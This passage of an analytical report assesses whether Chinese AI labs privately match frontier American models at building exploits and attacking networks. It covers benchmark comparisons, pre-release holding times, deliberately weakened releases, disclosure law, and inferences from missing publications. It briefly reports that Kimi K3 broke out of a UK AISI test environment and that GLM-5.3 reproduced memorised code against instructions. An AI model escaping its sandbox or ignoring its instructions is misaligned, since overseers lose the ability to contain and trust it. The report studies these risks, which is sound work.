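| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
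| ExploitBench, overall score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic's own exploit benchmark | Anthropic | 4% of tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Multi-stage attacks | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

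In Anthropic's ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 scored 12% and Mythos Preview 14%, according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference is six successes in 410 attempts, which could be chance. On Anthropic's own benchmark of 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which the model has to take full control of how a program runs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, a difference of two tasks. The comparison with other models on that benchmark is more informative, because GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved none of the tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

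Anthropic's researchers also worked directly with GLM-5.3. In one session, the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user opened a malicious web page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit chain from two publicly known flaws, which took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. These sessions show what the models can do with a skilled person's help, which is a lower standard than doing the work alone.

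CAISI's estimate seems to fit Anthropic's, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before August, but the two may agree less closely than that suggests. For Kimi K3, CAISI compared models with a trend line for leading American systems, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch's own trend line. If CAISI counted its four months from a similar line, GLM-5.3 could match the April trend and still be well below Mythos Preview.

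Neither of Anthropic's benchmarks tests an attack across a whole network, the other ability that set Mythos Preview apart. Irregular's scenarios come closer. GLM-5.3 finished three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did far better on a separate set of scenarios. This puts GLM-5.3 behind the autumn frontier, but without a score for Mythos Preview on the same 13 scenarios, we can't tell whether GLM-5.3 had reached the level Mythos Preview set in April.

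### Tests that Chinese models won

On November 23 the Israeli firm A Security published a test in which two Chinese models matched or beat five commercial ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, A Security generated web applications, planted 14 flaws in each test environment and added realistic defences, such as firewalls and limits on how fast a visitor can send requests. Each model then powered the firm's own system of four cooperating agents, which followed up the same 100 leads in each of three runs.

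DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once over the three runs. DeepSeek's lead may have been a single flaw, since 13 out of 14 is 93% and 12 out of 14 is 86%. The models differed more in cost. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 for the cheapest closed model and $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although those figures leave out parts of a full scan.

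This is decent evidence that the best Chinese models are good at testing web applications, especially for the price. It is of little use for judging whether they match Mythos, because the firm gave the models leads instead of having them decide where to look, and the comparison included no Anthropic models.

Z.ai had also done well in earlier private tests. The security blog Dual Use tested models on ten scenarios based on flaws its researchers had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on these scenarios, but UK AISI found that GLM-5.1's successor, GLM-5.2, only equalled Opus 4.6 on short tasks and was behind it on The Last Ones. Ten scenarios are too few to overturn the institute's result, but unlike the institute's ranges, they came from real systems.

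### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between tests arises because they measure different skills. Z.ai reports that its GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at reproducing flaws but 24 points lower at exploiting them. To reproduce a flaw in CyberGym, a model only has to cause a crash, while an exploit takes much more work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker has to turn a flaw into "exploit primitives", which are small, reliable abilities such as reading or changing a chosen piece of memory, and then combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview because it could do both.

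GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 by 0.7 points on CyberGym, or about 11 of the test's 1,507 flaws. That gap means little when the best models already score close to the maximum.

Two testers can use the same benchmark but count different things. On ExploitBench, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 54.4% and Anthropic gave it 12%, probably because Anthropic's figure counts only completed exploits. The benchmark's overall score must also give credit for partial progress, since Kimi K3 scored 32.2% without completing any exploits. The difference in scoring doesn't explain everything, though. GLM-5.3 is far below Mythos 5 on Z.ai's figures but almost level with Mythos Preview on Anthropic's, yet Anthropic rates Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on hacking. GLM-5.3 may complete the exploits it is good at and make little progress on the rest, or the two companies may have set up the test differently.

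Memorization can also inflate a score. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. CyberGym and ExploitBench are vulnerable to this problem because both use real flaws that developers have since repaired, often in public. A model that has memorized the repair needs less skill to find the flaw. Nobody has shown that memorization raised GLM-5.3's scores on either benchmark, and American models could have learned from the same public code. Memorization can't explain A Security's result, because the firm built its web applications for the test and no model could have trained on them.

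A model's test results depend a good deal on its harness, the software that lets it run commands, keep notes and recover from mistakes. In May the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo compared open models with Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs. The open models trailed on the harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap, according to his *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*. A better harness can help an American model just as well. When the software firm Graphistry tested models on 59 security problems, GLM-5.2 solved 28, tying some closed-model setups, but Claude Opus solved 35 inside Graphistry's own harness, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

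UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks its setup slightly underestimates them. It also gave the models equal budgets in tokens rather than money, which may favour the closed models. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help only if the model sometimes got past the steps where it usually fails.

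Safeguards have the opposite effect, making American models look less capable than they are in any test of the public versions. When the filters on Fable 5, Anthropic's model for general use, detect a hacking task, they send it to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scores about as well as that model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the filters also affect tests of other skills. On a set of demanding professional tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of those it answered itself, while 17.6% of those sent to Opus 4.8 were completed. UK AISI and CAISI avoided the problem by having the safeguards switched off, which most private testers cannot arrange. Open models have few safeguards that interfere with testing, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks.

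Each tester has a stake in the results. Z.ai wants customers, but it published the exploit scores on which its model lost, which makes its figures somewhat more believable. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, responding to CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek by declaring that "American AI dominates". The department would presumably prefer a long lag, but CAISI estimated a lag of only four months for GLM-5.3.

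Anthropic's interests are mixed. It sells closed models, wants more regulation and is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it benefits if people see free Chinese models as dangerous. But it gains nothing from telling customers that one of them nearly equals a model it considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic also ran both sides of the comparison, so an independent repeat of its 410 attempts would be more useful than another benchmark.

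### The forecasts of parity

Most forecasts of when China would match Mythos fell around the end of 2026. Tang Jie of Z.ai expected it by the end of that year, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, gave February 2027. The seven-month lag in the Financial Times article would put the date in November 2026. In April, the forecasting group Sentinel asked a similar question about open-source models from any country. Its forecasters' average answer was December 15, 2026, with a 90% range from May 17, 2026 to May 29, 2028.

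If parity only requires building exploits, and if Anthropic's results hold up, Z.ai reached it in August, three to six months before those dates. Sentinel's range included that month. If parity also requires carrying an attack through a network as well as Mythos Preview did in April, no published test yet shows that a Chinese model has reached it. Kimi K3's single success in ten is close, and GLM-5.3 is much better than Kimi K3 at exploits, so I expect the remaining gap to be small.

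These results still fall short of the frontier, which advanced in the meantime. Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Fable 5 by March 2027, but it defined that level by Epoch AI's index of general ability, not by hacking ability specifically. One of its forecasters expected Chinese developers to get there if current trends continued, and said a chip shortage was most likely to stop them.

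### What a released model cannot show about an unreleased one

By the day it released GLM-5.3, Z.ai had at least the skill that testers later measured in the model, and possibly more. The score doesn't show how much more, or when the company first had that skill.

Such a minimum can quickly go out of date, as it did in the summer of 2026. When UK AISI published its July results, the best Z.ai model it could test was GLM-5.2, which was about level with Opus 4.6. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a much stronger model, only weeks later, in August. Unless the company trained and tested it remarkably fast, GLM-5.3 was already finished or well advanced when the July results came out. Z.ai therefore probably had a hacking capability close to that of Mythos Preview for some time before the public knew about it. This was the ordinary gap between building a product and launching it, and nothing in the test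 results suggests that the company meant to keep the model secret.

The same scores are even weaker evidence about organisations that release nothing. A state agency could strengthen GLM-5.3 with further training and better tools, and could also combine it with other models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 on its own but approached problems differently, so the two together could do more than either one. Since August, anyone with enough computing power to run GLM-5.3 has been able to start such a project with a model near Mythos Preview's level at building exploits, without first training a frontier model in secret.

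## What release timing and weakened releases reveal

The published test results measure lags between release dates, so they leave out how long each developer had its model before releasing it. A short formula can correct for this, but it requires both holding times, which outsiders mostly have to estimate.

### Correcting release dates

Suppose an American developer first has some capability in month 0 and releases it H months later. A Chinese developer first has the same capability in month A and holds it for h months before release. The American release falls in month H and the Chinese one in month A + h, so the measured lag is A + h − H. Solving for A gives the actual lag:

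actual lag = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the American and Chinese developers hold their models for the same length of time before release, the gap between their release dates equals the actual lag. Each extra month the American developer waits makes the actual lag a month longer than that gap, and each extra month the Chinese developer waits makes it a month shorter.

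For example, CAISI estimates a measured lag of four months for GLM-5.3. If the American developer held its model for 1.5 months and the Chinese developer held its model for half a month, the actual lag would be 4 + 1.5 − 0.5, or 5 months. The 1.5 months is close to the 42 days between Anthropic giving its staff Mythos and announcing it. Hidden parity means an actual lag of zero, so the Chinese developer would have had to hold its model for 4 + 1.5, or 5.5 months.

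The measured lag is disputed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that, on an index of cyber tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. With the same holding times, the actual lag becomes seven to eight months, and hidden parity would require a hold of 7.5 to 8.5 months. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's August announcement gives January or February, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's tests, which put GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos Preview at building exploits. The choice of tests changes the estimated lag by two or three months, which is more than the entire American holding time assumed here.

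The formula has other weaknesses. It needs a release on both sides, so it can't be applied to a model that a developer never publishes. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so the formula has to use its announcement date instead of a release date. Capabilities also rarely emerge on a single day, as Mythos's successive checkpoints showed.

### How long developers hold their models

Most of the documented holding times are American, and they run from a few weeks to most of a year.

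| Model | Where the count starts | Time until release or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Internal use and safety testing | about 6 months |
| OpenAI o1 | First known existence of the underlying work, November 2023 | about 10 months |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Outside testers get access | at least 3 weeks |
| Anthropic Mythos Preview | Staff get an early version, February 24, 2026 | at least 6 weeks |
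| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Outside testers have access, April 2, 2026 | at least 3 weeks |

The figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Mythos come from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that must report on models they use in-house. The figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, comes from Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a blog post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Buck also puts GPT-4's wait at about seven months, counted from the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

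Holding times seem to have shrunk, but part of the apparent drop comes from starting each count at a different point. Outsiders know roughly when internal use of GPT-4 began, but for GPT-5 they know only that an outside tester got access three weeks before launch. OpenAI's own staff may have had the model much longer. The ten-month figure for o1 is probably too long, because it counts from an early research result, when OpenAI probably did not yet have the finished model.

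There is still good reason to expect shorter holds than in GPT-4's day. Buck argues that competition now pushes companies to publish soon after they finish training and testing, and he doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4, which fits Buck's argument. Frequent releases don't strictly limit how long a company can hold a model, since it can develop several at once, but they make a long hold a competitive disadvantage.

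Buck's median guess is that what someone learns from working inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, though he says he is not very sure of it. The estimate covers safety methods and training techniques as well as unreleased models, so it doesn't measure how long companies hold models before release.

He expects the trend to reverse if one company pulls clearly ahead, because it would then have less reason to publish. Delaney and colleagues add that if a model speeds up AI research, its developer may gain more by using it in-house than by selling it, which would also help competitors.

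There is much less evidence about release timing for Chinese developers. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters two weeks after announcing the model, but it had already trained and tested the model before the announcement. Regulatory delays in 2023 lasted up to six months, so a hold of 5.5 months is possible.

Z.ai's releases make it look unlikely that the company withheld a much stronger model. On the numbers above, Z.ai would have needed GLM-5.3's hacking skill in late February to match Anthropic. It would then have released GLM-5.2, a model about level with Opus 4.6, in June while withholding a much better one for a fourth month. OpenAI did something similar in late 2022, when it launched ChatGPT on an older model after training GPT-4, but it had no close rival. Z.ai competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba for the same users and could lose some by withholding its best model. A company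 working under state direction might accept that loss, so release dates are weak evidence of what such a company has.

### The case of GPT-5.5

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, outsiders did not know whether another American developer had anything comparable. OpenAI answered that question on April 23 by releasing GPT-5.5, so the case is a fair test of what release dates reveal.

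On April 7, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-5.4, released in March. Unlike Mythos Preview, it had not managed to finish The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network attack. Anyone judging OpenAI by its releases would have placed it well behind.

OpenAI appeared to have a better model coming. In March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that a model codenamed Spud had finished pretraining and that he expected a "very strong model" within weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI was also closing its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for Spud. But in the memo, as reported, Altman praised what the model could do for the economy and did not mention hacking.

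Outside testers already had GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made its announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) records that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined two pre-release checkpoints between April 2 and April 9. CAISI and UK AISI also tested the model's hacking ability before launch, and nearly 200 partners had early access. Some Nvidia employees had used it for several weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

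Even so, the public signals in those two weeks were confusing. On April 9, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners. Axios first tied the limited release to OpenAI's new model, Spud, then issued a correction that separated the two and described Spud's hacking ability as unclear. On April 14, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model with fewer restrictions for security work. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) saw this as OpenAI's answer to Mythos, though he also quoted the company's statement that it was preparing for "increasingly more capable models" over the next few months. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a weaker model than Spud, so observers who judged OpenAI by it were not judging the company's best model.

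GPT-5.5 performed close to Mythos Preview in tests. UK AISI found it the strongest model yet on its short hacking tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error. It solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks within five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. It finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which is not clearly worse than Mythos Preview's three. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack tasks from the security firm Irregular, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of runs. Epoch AI, which confirmed with Irregular that results from different companies are comparable, gives 29.2% for Mythos Preview. By May, a source who knew GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for vetted defenders, called it roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

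Building exploits was the exception. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 for days at a time against widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The model found credible flaws and in some cases gained limited control over memory, but it never produced a working exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgment about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something useful. The company had an interest in this conclusion, since it supported a rating of "High" instead of "Critical", the top level in its safety rules. But the two models' ExploitBench results are consistent with it.

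Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, while the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. OpenAI's model was therefore about four or five months behind Mythos Preview at the trend rate of progress, although the margins of error overlap.

GPT-5.5 was a closer match for the early Mythos checkpoint, so we can apply the lag formula to that pair using real dates. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic had held Mythos for at least 42 days, and OpenAI had held GPT-5.5 for at least 21. The actual lag was 16 + 42 − 21, or 37 days, assuming that both models had their hacking skill by the first date on record. SecureBio was testing biology, so its dates show that GPT-5.5 existed on April 2 but don't show how well it could hack. We can't apply the formula to the April version of Mythos because GPT-5.5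 never matched it at exploits.

So on April 7 an American rival was close, but not at full parity. OpenAI's hacking ability was a whole model generation ahead of its releases, but only for 16 days. Wendi Whitmore of the security firm Palo Alto Networks came closest to predicting the outcome. According to Axios, she said on the day of the announcement that similar models would be widely available within weeks or months.

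A Chinese case may not be resolved as quickly. The question about GPT-5.5 was resolved because OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and a developer that intended to stay silent would leave no comparable case to study.

### Chinese models in weakened form

A release can understate its developer's capabilities because the developer delayed it or because the developer weakened the model first. In the autumn of 2026, several Chinese companies began publishing models whose offensive hacking skill they had deliberately reduced.

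Moonshot gave the most detail. It presented Kimi K3.1 Pro as its most capable model in the three-trillion-parameter class and planned to publish the parameters by November 4. It said it had removed cyber-related material from the training text and the practice environments. The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without these changes scored 90.5%. If the score is a simple success rate, the changes doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The weakened model still beat its predecessor, Kimi K3.

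By Moonshot's own account, the company has had a better hacking model than the one it published. This is the clearest admission of its kind from a Chinese developer, but it is little evidence of how good the stronger model is. The test is internal, and nobody outside the company has verified the scores. Without American results on the same tasks, 90.5% could be well below Mythos Preview's level or well above it. Kimi K3's low score on ExploitBench doesn't help much either, because nobody knows how scores on the two tests correspond.

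The "similar version" may not be a finished product. Training a model of that size twice would be very expensive, so Moonshot may have compared two versions that shared most of their training, or run the comparison partway through training. Either method would let the company measure the effect of the reductions without producing a full-strength model ready for use.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish parameters that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This might mean the company thinks the unweakened version of its model is near that frontier. The statement might also reflect a general policy, or be a flattering way to describe a cautious decision.

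Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, according to the reporters Ding and Anderson, who give no scores. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said in Hong Kong that month that models' cyber ability "will reach a threshold" at which they can do real harm. His future tense suggests he did not think the danger had fully arrived, though a company official speaking in public has reasons to sound calm.

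Alibaba withheld the parameters of the newest model in its flagship Qwen series, one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, and reduced the model's offensive cyber ability. Customers can still test what the hosted model can do, but without the parameters outsiders cannot retrain the full model to see how much further it could go. The decision to withhold them fits the retreat from open publishing that Claudia Plattner, the German security official, described in May, though Alibaba's motive could equally be commercial.

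Z.ai had made nearly the opposite choice in August, when it released GLM-5.3 with deliberately strengthened hacking skills. Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during the two-week delay before the parameters became public. Z.ai also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before the open release, and it opened a disclosure site where it claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the parameters were public.

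The disclosure site is also a small clue about timing. Finding and checking thousands of flaws takes time, so Z.ai must have been running capable models on real software for some time before August. The site doesn't show how much of this work GLM-5.3 did. Earlier GLM models may have found many of the flaws, and Z.ai could have found the rest quickly by spending heavily.

The reductions are weak evidence of a hidden frontier model. They followed a Chinese proposal to ban exports of offensive AI tools, which gave every developer a reason to look careful, whether its model was exceptional or merely good. Kimi K3 had also broken out of a UK AISI test environment, as Ding and Anderson note, which was embarrassing for Moonshot regardless of how capable the model was. The reductions still raise the odds somewhat, because a company with a Mythos-level model would have even more reason to weaken it.

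The reductions also make later test results harder to interpret. Testers can switch off an American model's safeguards, as UK AISI and CAISI did, but they cannot restore knowledge that Moonshot left out of its model. From the autumn onwards, comparing a weakened Chinese release with an American model at full strength will overstate the lag. For example, if K3.1 Pro tested seven months behind and the unreduced version would have tested four months behind, three of the seven months would come from the reductions. GLM-5.3 does not have this problem because its developer had strengthened it, so it is the better guide to what Chinese labs could do in August.

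Open parameters also limit the effect, because other people can add the missing training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, called the removal of such material a good balance of cost and effectiveness but said that no existing method could eliminate the risk. Nobody has published an estimate of the cost of restoring K3.1 Pro's lost skill. If restoring it is cheap, the weakened release gives a capable attacker most of what the stronger model would have given.

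### What developers must say about unreleased models

Outsiders would have less need to estimate how long developers hold models before release if developers had to report the models they use only in-house. A few laws now partly address this but leave large gaps. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the European Union's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

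SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and the state receives neither the underlying test data nor any independent check. Some of the law's duties also apply to models that a company uses "extensively" inside, but the law doesn't define the word. RAISE has nearly the same text and adds a register of developers, though not of their models.

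A quarterly schedule is slow compared with how long developers held models internally in 2026. All 42 days between Anthropic's staff getting access to Mythos and the public announcement could fall between two summaries. Even a prompt report would have gone to officials in California rather than to the public.

European law is less clear. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use but exempts those it builds solely for scientific research, so coverage depends largely on where research ends. The accompanying code of practice commits companies to describing how they use their models, including to develop other models, but only if they sign it. The proposed American federal law would let officials demand code, data and parameters, but enforcement would begin only when a company releases a system, and officials would need to know which company to ask.

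Researchers want developers to disclose more. Delaney and colleagues say a developer should write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes first. One of their four priorities is a broad account of how internal models differ from public ones, such as a sudden jump in offensive hacking ability. Under their proposal, Anthropic would have had to report Mythos's abilities soon after its staff began using the model.

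They would publish a general summary and leave sensitive details to regulators and trusted testers, partly because a full report could alert competitors to a new model long before its release. They admit that such reports are hard to verify, since a developer could understate what its models can do. They think developers would have little temptation to do this, because the written record could later expose a false claim. This reasoning holds for a company that answers to the regulator reading the report, but much less for one working secretly with its own government.

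Direct access to unreleased models would settle more than any written report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which the testing organisation examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The trial covered February 16 to March 16, overlapping with Mythos's first weeks inside Anthropic. It shows that companies will let outsiders examine unreleased models if the terms suit them. But METR was studying whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, and all four companies are American.

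The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly has not covered open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In any case, a Chinese developer that uses a model only internally has little reason to show it to American or European officials. China's own pre-release checks may not cover an unreleased model either.

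## What publications and their absence reveal

Researchers often publish work that never becomes a product, so papers and public databases can give clues about a programme that has released no model to test. Analysts infer that a country has a strong programme if it produces many papers on AI and hacking, and that the work has become secret if people who used to publish on the subject suddenly stop. Someone who accepts both inferences without conditions can treat either more or fewer papers as a sign of strength, so no publication record could count against a hidden capability.

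### Flyorov's letter to Stalin

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who co-discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, made the classic successful argument from silence. He joined the army after the German invasion in 1941 but kept trying to follow uranium research in his spare time. He noticed that foreign journals had stopped carrying articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war, according to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. Scientific Russia adds that he found nothing new by the scientists who had worked on the problem. He concluded that foreign governments had classified the research because they were building an atomic bomb.

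Flyorov wrote to several scientists and officials. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote to Stalin and the physicist Igor Kurchatov in 1942. On September 28 of that year, Stalin approved a decision to resume uranium research. Sergei Kaftanov, the State Defence Committee's official for science, later recalled that Flyorov's letters were one of the essential reasons for the decision.

Flyorov could make this inference because he knew the normal rate of publication. A group that averages six papers a year, published at random times, has about a 22% chance (e^−1.5) of publishing nothing in a given three months, but only about a 0.25% chance (e^−6) of publishing nothing for a year. A group that averages one paper a year has a 37% chance of a blank year, so a blank year from that group means very little.

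He also knew the authors. One physicist might retire or change subject, but it would be odd for everyone in a small field to do so at once. The journals still reached him without the fission articles, which pointed to a decision about fission in particular rather than to the main innocent explanation, that the war could have disrupted journals or drawn physicists into other military work.

Retellings have simplified the Flyorov story. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* describes how Soviet spies had reported the British and American efforts soon after the invasion, and the Wilson Center credits both scientists and intelligence reports with prompting Stalin to act. The missing papers were therefore one piece of evidence among several, and they showed only that others were working on a bomb. The United States did not explode one until July 1945, so anyone who took the missing papers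 in 1942 as proof of a finished weapon would have been wrong by about three years. People also remember Flyorov because he was right, and nobody keeps a list of the cases in which a lack of publications turned out to mean nothing.

### Delays in China's flaw database

The best-documented attempt to infer Chinese cyber activity from a gap in a public record concerns China's National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD). CNNVD publishes descriptions of software flaws so that users can protect themselves, much as the US National Vulnerability Database does. The office that runs it belongs to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), an intelligence service that has a use for flaws users have not yet repaired.

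In *The Dragon Is Winning* (2017), the American cybersecurity company Recorded Future first measured how quickly the two databases listed flaws. It covered 17,940 flaws that became public between September 2015 and September 2017 and that both databases later listed. The Chinese database was usually much faster.

| Time from first public mention to listing | US database | CNNVD |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 33 days | 13 days |
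| Three-quarters of flaws | 20 days | 6 days |
| Nine-tenths of flaws | 92 days | 18 days |

A month later, Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* identified 268 outliers, about 1.5% of the total, which the US database listed within six days but CNNVD took more than 28 days to list. The company suspected that the MSS had held some of these flaws back while it assessed whether its hackers could use them, or while they were already using them.

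One outlier was a flaw in Microsoft Office that CNNVD listed 57 days after it became public. During that time, researchers reported that a suspected Chinese hacking group was using the flaw against financial firms in Russia and Central Asia. The longest delay, 236 days, concerned a backdoor in a Shanghai company's phone software that sent users' text messages to a server in China. Neither CNNVD entry contained extra analysis that might explain the delay. However, officials might also have delayed the second entry to spare a Chinese company embarrassment.

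The statistics are weaker than they look. Recorded Future found that 43% of the outliers were high-severity flaws, compared with about a third of all flaws, and put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.016%. But the US database lists severe flaws fastest, as the company says, and a flaw could only become an outlier if the US database had listed it within six days. This rule would raise the share of severe flaws among the outliers even if CNNVD's delays were random. It would be fairer to compare the outliers with other flaws that the US database listed just as quickly.

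Recorded Future also examined 32 flaws exploited by malware that Chinese state hackers use. The US database listed 31 of them first, although CNNVD was first for 43% of flaws overall. But CNNVD listed 30 of the 32 within six days, and its later listings may have an innocent explanation. When a software maker coordinates its announcement with the US database, CNNVD normally follows a day later, and such coordination may be common for the serious flaws that spies like to use.

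The company's own comparison group supports the same conclusion. Of 13 flaws used by the Equation Group, hackers associated with America's National Security Agency, the US database had listed 11 first. If the true rate were the same for both groups, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear by chance about one time in five. The MSS had no reason to protect American hacking tools, so much of the pattern probably reflects the kind of flaw spies choose.

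The better evidence comes from flaws that a company announced on the same day. CNNVD listed two minor flaws from a Microsoft update after 36 days and four more serious ones after 57. It listed the minor flaws in a Cisco batch after 42 days and the rest after 148. These comparisons hold the software maker and the announcement date constant, although there were only three such batches. The study makes selective delay plausible but doesn't establish how often it happened.

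### The altered dates

In February 2018 Recorded Future checked CNNVD again and found that it had backdated 267 of the 268 outliers by an average of 57 days, so that their publication dates matched or preceded the American ones. *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports the same change to 72 of 75 newer outliers. A sample of ordinary entries showed no changes. Recorded Future had never published the full list of outliers, so CNNVD's staff must have worked out the company's method and applied it themselves.

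CyberScoop's *China’s national vulnerability database is merely a tool for its intelligence agencies* describes the episode as an apparent "sloppy cover-up". Recorded Future took the changes as tacit confirmation that the MSS was screening flaws for its own use and saw no other logical explanation. But officials might have backdated the entries out of embarrassment, since their database had just received bad publicity for slow entries, whatever had caused the delays. The changes are clearer proof of deliberate falsification than of its motive.

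Anyone who repeated the first study with data downloaded after the falsification would have found almost no outliers, and might have concluded that Recorded Future had made a mistake. The company could show that it hadn't because it had kept dated screenshots. Cary and Del Rosso later found that the MSS had wiped older data from the site, and that the monthly reports broke off in November 2017, the month of the first study.

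An organisation that knows what outsiders are watching can also adjust what it publishes. Western governments could have allowed some harmless fission papers to be published, leaving a less obvious gap for Flyorov to notice. Today, a Chinese lab could move one team into secret work while its other teams kept publishing at the usual rate. Analysts can protect themselves somewhat by saving dated copies and keeping some of their methods private. Recorded Future did both, but because it shared its newer tracking techniques only with customers, outsiders cannot check whether they work.

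### The 2021 reporting rule

By then, China was also sending fewer of its discoveries abroad. In 2017, Qihoo 360's chief executive argued that software flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Chinese teams had dominated the leading international hacking contests for at least a decade, but the Atlantic Council notes that this ended in 2018, when the government stopped researchers from taking part. The country set up its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, whose participants had to report their findings to the government first, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

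This silence fit Flyorov's standards very well, because well-known researchers had shared discoveries steadily and then suddenly stopped. Outsiders also knew the cause, a ban on taking part. The researchers were presumably as skilled as before, and the main change was who heard about their discoveries.

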